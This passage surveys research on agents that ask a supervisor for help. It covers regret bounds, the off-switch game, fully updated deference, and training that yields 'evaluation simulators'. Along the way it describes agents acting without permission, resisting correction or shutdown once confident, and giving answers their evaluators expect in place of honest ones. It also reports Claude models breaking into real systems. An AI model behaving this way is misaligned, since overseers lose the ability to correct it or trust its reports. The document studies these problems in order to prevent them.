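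In a run of a million steps with 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that has asked in almost none of the sections has to guess at nearly every step, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Its risks add up to 500,000 / 40,000 = 12.5, so its chance of surviving the run is about exp(−12.5), or 4 in a million, whereas the supervisor would have been certain to survive.

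This agent could protect itself by asking once in each section, which would take 10,000 queries, or 1% of its steps. But the theorem allows the environment to depend on how many queries the algorithm makes, so it can have twice as many sections as queries. At least half of the sections then get no query, and the agent acts wrongly on about a quarter of all steps. With Q queries and L = 1, its chance of survival is at most about exp(−T/(32Q)).

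| Queries in a million steps | Sections | Agent's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 200,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 20,000 | 4% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 2,000 | 3 in 100 trillion |

The formula depends only on the ratio of steps to queries. A longer run with more queries is no safer if the agent asks on the same share of steps, and it is more dangerous if that share falls.

In these environments, what is safe in one section is unrelated to what is safe in the next. Few real supervisors would choose their actions like this. The theorem shows only that a guarantee requires stronger assumptions about the supervisor than local generalization, not that asking rarely is unsafe in practice.

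### A rule that combines learning and distance

The extra assumption limits how complicated the supervisor's policy can be. A common measure of this is the VC dimension of a class of policies, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1. It contains policies that brake for a given obstacle and policies that don't, but none that brakes for the farther of two obstacles and not the nearer one. The class of policies in the construction with 10,000 independent sections has a VC dimension of 10,000.

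A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are random and not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can pick every situation, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the learner is told the right answer after every guess. The Littlestone dimension of the braking policies is infinite, because the adversary can always place the next obstacle in the middle of the range where the learner can't yet tell whether to brake.

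Under either condition, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm that keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. On each step it works as follows:

1. It picks a candidate, favouring those with high weights, and notes the action this candidate proposes.
2. With a small probability, it queries the supervisor whatever the situation, and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
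3. If it hasn't asked at random, it looks among its stored answers for the nearest situation in which the supervisor chose the proposed action. If that situation is farther away than a fixed limit r, it queries the supervisor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random queries keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance rule limits the risk each mistake adds. When the agent acts without asking, it takes an action that the supervisor chose in a situation within distance r of the current one. By local generalization, a mistake then adds at most L × r to the risk, so the regret is at most the number of mistakes times L × r. With 50 mistakes, L = 1 and r = 0.001, this bound is 0.05.

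The distance rule does not depend on the agent's confidence. After a CoinRun agent has jumped over the coin, all the candidates on its list might propose going right. The agent would still have to ask if the encoding places this moment far from every stored situation in which the supervisor went right. Signals based on action probabilities fail in this case.

### The effect of dimension

With suitable settings, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is again how many numbers describe a situation. Regret and the share of steps with a query both approach zero, but much more slowly when n is large. For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are as follows.

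| Numbers per situation | Queries | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 0.93 |

With ten numbers, the agent may ask on 72% of its steps and still be 52 percentage points less likely to survive than the supervisor. Reducing that gap to one percentage point would take 10⁴² steps. These are upper limits, and an agent may do much better in a particular environment, but nobody can rely on that in advance.

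The number of dimensions matters because the agent needs an earlier answer close to every situation it might meet. It needs 10 answers to have one in every interval of length 0.1 between 0 and 1. Covering a square with cells of the same width takes 100 answers, and covering ten dimensions takes 10 billion. The full bound on queries also includes the greatest distance between any two situations, raised to the power n, where n is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, doubling that distance multiplies this part of the bound by 1,024.

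For situations described by a single number, the paper also analyzes a simpler algorithm whose bounds include all the constants. It divides the line into short intervals, and the agent asks once in each. When the agent has used an interval many times, the algorithm splits it in half. The half containing the earlier question keeps its answer, and the agent asks again only when it meets a situation in the other half. Suppose all situations lie between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the supervisor's answer changes at only one point, as with the braking policies. Over a million steps, one setting of the algorithm guarantees regret of at most 0.01 with at most 100,000 questions, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

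If each answer takes three minutes, 100,000 answers take 5,000 hours, and this is an easy case. The agent asks less often in longer runs, but the rate falls slowly. Under the general bound for one number, the agent asks on 10% of steps in a run of a million steps and on 1% in a run of a trillion.

### Earning reward as well

An agent also has to do its job, and its actions affect which situations it meets next. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent in such an environment could earn nearly as much reward as its supervisor without resets or frequent questions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that it can. They measure regret as the difference in reward between two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the supervisor and one by the agent. If the supervisor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret includes all the reward it misses by not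 being in Heaven.

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. An example with invented numbers shows how they fit together. It has a million steps, situations described by one number, and L = 1. It also assumes that a learner who hears the right answer after every step would make at most five mistakes in total.

1. **From constant feedback to feedback on request.** The agent asks at random on about k steps and trains the learner only on those answers. The bound on mistakes grows by a factor of T/k. With k = 100,000, the agent makes at most 50 mistakes on average instead of five.
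2. **From ordinary mistakes to irreversible ones.** The agent adds the distance rule. With r = 0.001, the 50 mistakes add at most 0.05 to the total risk. The rule itself requires further queries, on the order of a few thousand in this example.
3. **From avoiding irreversible errors to earning reward.** The algorithm stays the same. The lost reward is at most about T times the added risk, or 50,000 out of a possible million.

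The factor T in the last reduction reflects the fact that one slip early in the run can cost all the later reward.

The algorithm for avoiding irreversible errors also earns reward because its guarantee covers every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. Some of these payoffs treat any departure from the supervisor's likely future as an error, so an algorithm that is safe under all of them has to stay close to what the supervisor would do. Safety in a single environment wouldn't imply reward, since an agent that stands still might also avoid irreversible errors. The proof divides the lost reward into the part from reaching worse states and the part from choosing worse actions in the states the agent does reach, and it limits each.

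This also requires local generalization for the environment's transitions. Copying an answer from a nearby state must not change the probabilities of the possible next states by more than L times the distance between the two states. In Heaven or Hell, the agent starts with no stored answers, so the distance rule makes it ask, and it follows the supervisor to Heaven.

The final bounds on the total lost reward and the number of queries are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, each bound is about 32,000 if one number describes each situation and about 534,000 if ten numbers do. With ten, the agent might ask on more than half of its steps and still lose over half of the reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They also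 note that the agent begins with no knowledge. If it started with a collection of the supervisor's past decisions, it wouldn't need to cover the whole space with its own questions.

### Testing the assumptions

The agent has to compute distances exactly, which amounts to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Real detectors are far from perfect, and in CoinRun they mostly failed to detect that the coin had moved. The agent's features seem to leave out the coin. Local generalization is false for any encoding that does this, because two situations that need different answers can be at distance zero from each other.

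The assumption also fits sudden accidents poorly. Plaut gives the example of two vehicles that pass within inches of each other. This is very similar to a collision, but the near miss is harmless and the collision may be irreparable. A smoothness assumption can accommodate this only if L is very large or the encoding puts the two situations far apart. Since the regret bound is proportional to L, a bound of 0.01 for L = 1 becomes 10 for L = 1,000, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. Close calls would be valuable to learn from because they show that an action was dangerous without doing the damage, but Plaut lists learning from them as an open problem.

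Designers must also know a class of policies that contains the supervisor's. Nobody can write down a class that certainly contains the policy of a human surgeon or driver. A broader class is safer, but a higher VC dimension weakens the bounds and makes the computation much harder. When situations are random, the algorithm replaces the class with a finite list of up to (41/ε)^d policies, where d is the VC dimension and ε sets how closely the list approximates the class. With a million steps and situations described by one number each, ε is 0.0001, and the list has up to 410,000 policies for d = 1 and about 10⁵⁶ for d = 10.

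In the model, the supervisor always answers immediately and gives the same answer in the same situation. Human supervisors get tired, take time to reply and change their minds. The model includes no penalty for waiting and no fallback policy for when no answer comes. It also assumes that the n numbers contain everything relevant, so the supervisor never has to answer with incomplete information.

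Even if all of this holds, the agent is only about as safe as its supervisor. A supervisor who avoids an irreversible error with probability 0.9999 on each step gets through 10,000 steps without one only 37% of the time. An agent with a regret of 0.01 might then do so 36% of the time. That meets the guarantee but would be unacceptable for a surgical robot. Over a million steps, the same supervisor is practically certain to fail, so even an agent that fails on its first step has almost no regret. For a 99% chance of getting through a million steps, the supervisor's risk of an irreversible error must be no more than about one in 100 million per step.

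Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge that low regret means little with a poor supervisor. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications in which even the best supervisor is not almost always safe. Their bounds also hold for runs of a given length, so designers can use them to limit the risk the agent adds in the period before even a good supervisor would probably fail.

### Learners that know what they know

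An earlier paper, *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), made different assumptions. It introduced a framework for learners whose exploration affects which examples they see. The learner must be accurate whenever it makes a prediction, but it can say "I don't know" instead and then learn from the answer.

In the braking example, a learner that knows the supervisor brakes for any obstacle closer than some fixed distance has to ask only about obstacles between the farthest one for which the supervisor braked and the nearest one for which they didn't. If a million obstacles appear at random distances, the learner asks fewer than 30 questions on average and never makes a mistake. But an adversary who chooses where the obstacles appear can make it ask every time by placing each one between those two distances.

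Few questions are enough only if the learner is also right about the form of the policy. If the supervisor brakes for distant ambulances too, the learner will drive on without asking, because it ruled out that possibility from the start. An agent that considers only goals such as "go right" and "go right quickly" would be just as confident in CoinRun.

### Bayesian agents that ask

A Bayesian agent keeps many hypotheses about the world and updates their probabilities as it observes more. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes such an agent cautious by having it plan for the worst case among its most probable hypotheses. The agent collects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across that set.

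Suppose an agent has three hypotheses with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A shortcut is worth 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0.1 under the third, while a familiar route is worth 0.5 under all of them. With β at 85%, the agent considers only the two most probable hypotheses and takes the shortcut, which is worth at least 0.8 under both. With β at 95%, it considers all three and takes the familiar route.

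Such an agent would rarely try anything new by itself, so it sometimes lets the supervisor choose the action. To decide when, it samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the supervisor's policy, using their current probabilities. It then calculates the value the supervisor would achieve if both were true, and asks if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the supervisor's value is 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent asks 20% of the time.

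Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the supervisor, while its probability of asking tends to zero. They also prove that, for a given kind of event that has never happened, designers can set β high enough that the agent will very probably never be the first to cause it, even if they can't define the event formally. For the coffee robot, "a vase breaks" could be such an event. But once the supervisor has broken a vase, the guarantee no longer applies to the robot breaking another.

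The agent is an idealization, because in general nobody can compute its beliefs in practice. Designers also can't predict how many questions it will ask just from knowing that its probability of asking tends to zero. The comparison with the supervisor starts from wherever the agent already is, so the fall into Hell wouldn't count as a failure, and only the result about precedent addresses that fall.

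Cohen and Hutter argue that people may avoid a disaster when they act themselves, yet fail to recognize the unfamiliar series of actions an agent would use to cause it. All the agents in these proofs therefore ask the supervisor what to do, not whether a proposed action is safe. This design also fits the evidence that people approve too many dangerous commands.

Kosoy bounds regret in environments with traps, assuming that the supervisor never enters one and has at least some small chance of choosing the best action. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the supervisor's policy. It acts by itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the supervisor might take the same action. Since the supervisor never enters a trap, such an action must be safe. In Heaven or Hell, the agent would start with two hypotheses that differ on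 which action the supervisor might take, so it would ask once, see what the supervisor does and discard the hypothesis that this rules out.

The bound on the number of queries in this approach grows only with the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, which is about 32 for a horizon of a million steps. But it also grows with the 1.5 power of the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses multiply it by 1,000.

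This agent can come close to the best possible reward even if the supervisor seldom chooses the best action, whereas agents that follow the distance rule are guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the supervisor. The stronger result requires that the environment have a finite number of states, that one of the hypotheses be correct, and that the supervisor never make an irreversible error.

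## When an agent has reason not to ask or not to follow the answer

The algorithms in these proofs ask whenever their rules require it, and they always follow the answer. An agent that plans how to reach a goal might instead evaluate asking like any other action, and ask only if it expects the answer to help. Its choice then depends on how sure it is of the goal and how reliable it thinks the supervisor is.

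### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice in a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action, and only the human knows what that action is worth to them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or ask permission by proposing the action and waiting. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, so the two have no conflict of interest.

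Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability e. Acting at once is worth, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

If the robot asks, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

When p is at least one half, acting is at least as good as switching off, and asking beats acting only if e is below 1 − p.

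With p = 0.6, acting is worth 2, and asking a supervisor who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5. The robot would gain by asking even a supervisor who errs 39% of the time. With p = 0.99, acting is worth 9.8, and asking the same supervisor is worth 9.4. The robot should act alone unless the supervisor errs less than 1% of the time, and even a perfect supervisor would add just 0.1.

But p is the robot's own estimate. If the robot is 99% sure that a harmful action is good, it expects to lose 0.4 by asking, even though asking would cut the average loss from 10 to 0.5. An agent that is sure of a wrong goal therefore sees little value in asking, although it has the most to gain from an answer. Anthropic judged that the Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 had discounted evidence that the systems were real, so they may have been in a similar position.

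The calculation changes again if the agent doesn't share the human's interests at all. Suppose an agent did plan this way, unlike the CoinRun agent, and its goal was to reach the wall. Running past the coin would be worth +10 to it with certainty. A supervisor who wants the coin would refuse nearly every time, so e, judged by the agent's goal, is close to 1, and asking is worth close to 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a robot that does share the human's interests. If the human always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's permission or refusal is evidence of whether the action is good, so the robot has no reason to regret either answer. A robot that is already certain whether the action is good gains nothing by asking, and does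 worse by asking if the human might make a mistake that matters. The robot also has no reason to wait for the human's decision if it regards being switched off as a random event rather than as information about the action.

### How the supervisor's mistakes affect the choice

Supervisors can err by refusing good actions or by allowing harmful ones, and the two errors affect the robot's choice differently. Let r be the share of good actions that the supervisor refuses and b the share of harmful actions that the supervisor blocks. When p is at least one half, asking beats acting if

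p × r < (1 − p) × b.

A supervisor who approves everything has r = 0 and b = 0, so the robot neither gains nor loses by asking. In Anthropic's study, human testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. With b = 0.136 and p = 0.99, asking is worthwhile only if the supervisor refuses fewer than about 0.14% of good actions. Careless approval therefore lets harmful actions through and weakens the agent's incentive to ask.

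Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error more favourably. In their model, the human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random decisions. With β = 2, the human wrongly refuses 38% of actions worth 1 but only 0.7% of actions worth 10, so mistakes happen mainly when little is at stake. The testers who missed most of the clearly dangerous commands did not follow this pattern.

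Sometimes a task's goal is clear but the person involved is a poor judge of the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car whose only passenger is a toddler going to preschool. The car should drive there safely, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot less certain strengthened its incentive to ask, but past some point it also made the robot less useful. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff.

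Even a careful supervisor and a well-meaning agent can disagree if they have seen different things. Suppose an agent wants to install a software update that is worth +10 if it works and −30 if it is faulty, and half of such updates are faulty. The agent has seen the update pass a decisive test. The supervisor hasn't seen the test and refuses, because the average update is worth −10. If the agent can't show the supervisor the result, it does better by installing the update without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses such cases. An agent that shares the human's interests never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human who knows everything relevant, but it may have reason not to defer when each sees only part of the situation. Simple remedies, such as giving the human more information, can make the problem worse.

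### Wrong models of what people want

An agent can be uncertain about its goal and still not consider the right one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step, learns from the orders what the human wants, and then decides whether to obey. If the human sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is correct, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the human's preferences does better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. This can be desirable. For example, a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

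The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something people care about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of those features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

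Missing features reduce obedience. Suppose a car's model assumes that people care only about speed and want to go either as fast or as slowly as possible. The owner, who also cares about safety, orders a medium speed. No preference in the model makes medium the best choice, so the car treats the order as a mistake and drives fast or slowly instead. Likewise, an agent whose features leave out the coin could not make sense of an order to turn back for it.

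Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to check whether its model is missing features that matter to the human. The robot obeys the first several orders (ten in their simulation), even when it estimates that another action would be better. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action if that order had been its only evidence of what the human wants. If it often would not have, its model probably can't represent what the human wants, so it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them otherwise. For now, they advise building robots that err on the side of obedience.

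Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that this check would miss. An agent's software treats two actions as the same, although one is better than the other. The human always orders the better one. The agent predicts every order, so it passes the check, and from then on it always performs the worse one.

Carey's main example is a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the human knows. A safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the agent calculates the second value as 54 instead of −50. The agent is still uncertain about the human's preference, but it chooses the risky action either way because 2 and 54 are both better than 1. No order can change its choice, and adding an off switch doesn't help, because the agent values shutting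 down at 0.

The faulty agent meets the harmful case 5% of the time, which lowers its average result by 2.5. Even with the best possible results in every other case, the average is about −1. Carey then considers an agent with a fixed rule to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The human can now order the safe action and stop any agent that disobeys. The result is 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

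The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether the behaviour of such agents is a feature or a bug. The behaviour is a feature if the agent's model is right, but supervisors give orders to stop mainly when something has gone wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents have a correct model and 100 have a faulty one. If supervisors mistakenly order 1% of the correct agents to stop, and rightly order 90% of the faulty ones to stop, then 90 of the 99 orders are justified. If every agent followed its own calculations, the 90 faulty agents would disobey as confidently as the nine that were right to disobey.

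Carey accepts that the proofs about the off-switch game hold when the agent's model has no errors. But people need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on a flawless model. He recommends a small shutdown module that people can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to interfere with it.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has raised the problem of fully updated deference, which applies even without a programming error. An agent defers because the supervisor knows something about the goal that the agent doesn't, but it can learn this from the supervisor's answers and behaviour. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it gets no new information from the supervisor's objections, so it acts on its own estimate of the goal. If that estimate is wrong, the agent has no more reason to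 accept correction than one that started with the wrong goal.

In the off-switch game, an agent can lose its reason to defer as it grows more confident. An agent that is 60% sure its action is right gains by asking a supervisor who errs 5% of the time. If the supervisor's answers raise its confidence to 99%, it expects to do better by acting alone. Designers want this when the agent has learned the right goal, because it no longer needs help. But an agent that is just as confident in a wrong goal has the same reason to stop asking.

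*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an imaginary AI system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks which colour they like, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips. The true answer doesn't bring the system any closer to what people want, because it was uncertain about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips. In the same way, a CoinRun agent could ask which part of the wall to touch without ever considering the coin.

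More answers may not help, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a goal that starts at zero. In the earlier example of an ideal learner, each answer of "left" multiplied the odds of the goal "get the coin" by 19. If those odds had started at zero, they would have stayed at zero after any number of answers.

In the article, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replies to Yudkowsky that the paperclip example assumes a system that gives zero probability to every goal except a few terrible ones. Russell says designers should start with a broad range of possible goals and let the evidence narrow it. If the system learns a slightly wrong goal that still gives people 99.9% of what the right one would, he thinks they are probably far better off than without the system. He also argues that a rule for learning people's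 values is much easier to write than the values themselves, just as it is easier to write a method for finding square roots than to guess the root of a trillion-digit number.

Yudkowsky agrees that the rule would be simpler, but he expects every rule anyone can now state to end up far from human values. He adds that an agent doesn't have to be certain before it stops learning. It stops when further evidence no longer seems worth gathering, and because it can foresee this, it may have reason to resist correction before then. A mistake in the learning rule is a particular problem, because the agent would judge any attempt to correct the rule by the goal the faulty rule produces.

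The article concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Carey's sign error is a small example, since no order could change that agent's choice. Russell's argument is sound for an agent that considers the right goal from the start and understands how people's behaviour reflects it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states similar conditions for deference: calibrated uncertainty about the goal and a human whose interventions are rational enough to be informative. Designers can't confirm that an agent's uncertainty is calibrated by observing that it asks questions, because the paperclip system asks questions too.

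An agent with a long future should at least be slow to stop asking. If it will act for 10,000 days, a day of questions takes up 0.01% of that time. That day is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.01% chance that the answers will double the value of everything the agent does afterwards. Uncertainty about the goal can therefore give people a long period in which the agent accepts correction. People would have to use this period to find any goal the agent has left out, because the agent won't ask about it.

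### Building uncertainty in during training

Plaut does not expect a misaligned agent to cooperate, so he proposes that an agent ask its supervisor questions as part of the training meant to prevent misalignment. This training may continue after deployment. Designers would give the agent an incentive to ask by making it uncertain about its true objective.

The off-switch game supports the last step, at least for an agent whose goal is to do what its designers want and whose supervisor is good enough, but it doesn't show how to produce such an agent. Plaut refers to his theoretical work for a concrete example, but the algorithm there asks because of a distance rule and has no goal that could conflict with the answer. A neural network that learns from rewards might learn a proxy rule for when to ask, such as "ask when the task looks like those where questions earned a reward". It would then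 ask at the right times in training without being uncertain about its objective.

Programmers can write a range of possible goals directly into some kinds of software. According to the article on fully updated deference, nobody knows how to do this in deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Russell replies that the difficulty is specific to deep learning, and that future systems may combine it with methods that are easier to program. Until they do, Plaut's proposal depends on training to make the system uncertain about its goal.

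The CoinRun agent had already learned to go right when researchers gave it a way to ask. Brown and Young found that goals from early training persisted after a second stage of training, so uncertainty that designers add late may not replace a goal the agent already pursues. Plaut also treats the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a distribution shift. An agent that asks reliably while people are watching may not ask when they stop.

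Another approach, which doesn't rely on uncertainty, is to give the agent several objectives in a strict order, with safety first. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes this and proves that no single reward function can guarantee all of five standard requirements for a correctable agent across a broad class of environments. Suppose one action scores 1 for deference and 20 for the task, and another scores 0 and 1,000. The agent chooses the first, because no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. This deference would not fade as the agent learned more about its task. But if the agent learns its top objective through training, it could learn a proxy for that objective too.

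### Would a capable agent ask which goal was meant?

Some people expect the problem to shrink as agents become more capable. They argue that an agent clever enough to be dangerous would notice that two goals fit its experience and ask which one its designers meant. The forum essay *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* develops this argument for AI systems that can do scientific research, and its writer applied it to CoinRun in a November 2023 comment.

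The essay argues that a system that does research must keep several hypotheses in mind, update them on evidence, and find safe experiments that take few resources to decide between them. It must also be cautious where its models may no longer hold. The same abilities apply to working out what people want, since that is a scientific question like any other. If such a system saw a coin in the middle of a level, it would realize that "get the coin" and "go right" both fit its past rewards, and it would run a safe test or ask. A system without these abilities would be poor at research and, the essay argues, therefore less dangerous.

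The essay covers only "value learners", which already try to find out what people prefer and act on it. It predicts disaster for research systems with a fixed goal written by humans. Its argument therefore assumes an agent that wants to satisfy people, but after goal misgeneralization an agent may not want this.

An agent can know what its designers meant it to do without wanting to do it. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning what people want the easy step, which even a permanently misaligned agent would take because the knowledge is useful. An agent whose goal is the wall could be 99% sure that its designers meant the coin. This would help it predict what they will do, but it would still value running past the coin at +10. It has no reason to ask which goal they meant, because neither answer would change what it wants.

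Existing models already fail at times to act on what they have worked out. Qwen2.5-3B chose option A against its own correct reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 submitted answers to HiL-Bench tasks it had just called impossible. Neither case involves a planner with a settled goal of its own.

The argument is stronger for agents that do share their designers' aim. The best models of late 2026 pass far more HiL-Bench tasks than the best models of that spring, which fits the claim that capability helps an agent notice missing information. But in that benchmark, the information helps the agent complete a task it is already trying to do. The essay also doesn't claim that capability alone will bring the necessary caution. Its writer knew of no way to get all of the required abilities from just a neural network with the training methods of the time.

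### Whether to trust the agent's own account

A supervisor could question the agent, for example about what it has observed and whether anything is at risk. In a June 2026 paper, Friedl and colleagues examine whether training can guarantee honest answers about "latent" facts, which the people asking can't observe. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports what is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. A mistaken agent can therefore give an honest answer that isn't truthful.

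Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent are also true. Developers might therefore try to train honesty by rewarding true answers, but they can reward only what an evaluator believes to be true. An agent may instead learn to predict which answers the evaluator would consider correct and give those. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an "evaluation simulator".

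In one example, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Suppose the engineer labels 10,000 pieces of code, all correctly. An honest, accurate agent and an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the engineer would say, both get a perfect score. In use, the agent meets code with faults too subtle for the engineer to see. The honest agent reports the faults it finds, while the simulator calls the code correct because the engineer would.

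The main theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the simulator. A second theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes mistakes in training and an agent can learn to predict them. If the engineer mislabels 200 of the 10,000 pieces in a predictable way, the honest agent matches 9,800 labels and the simulator matches all 10,000, so every agent that performs optimally in training is a simulator.

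The main theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that training will usually produce a simulator. It applies only to training that judges agents by their behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback based on an agent's internal workings might help, but they do not offer a solution. They assume in their proofs that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and note that without this assumption, even defining an honest answer could be hard.

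A supervisor can rely least on an agent's answers about facts that nobody can check. Suppose the coffee robot has learned to answer "Is anything fragile in the way?" from people who judged its answers by a camera image. Later, when the robot is in use, a vase stands behind the coffee machine, where the robot's touch sensor detects it but the camera doesn't show it. An honest robot would mention the vase, but one that has learned to predict what people would conclude from the image would answer that the way is clear, and the supervisor would have no reason to withhold permission. The supervisor needs another source of evidence, such as a second camera.

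People can also read the reasoning a language model writes before it acts. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this check is becoming less reliable as frontier models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.
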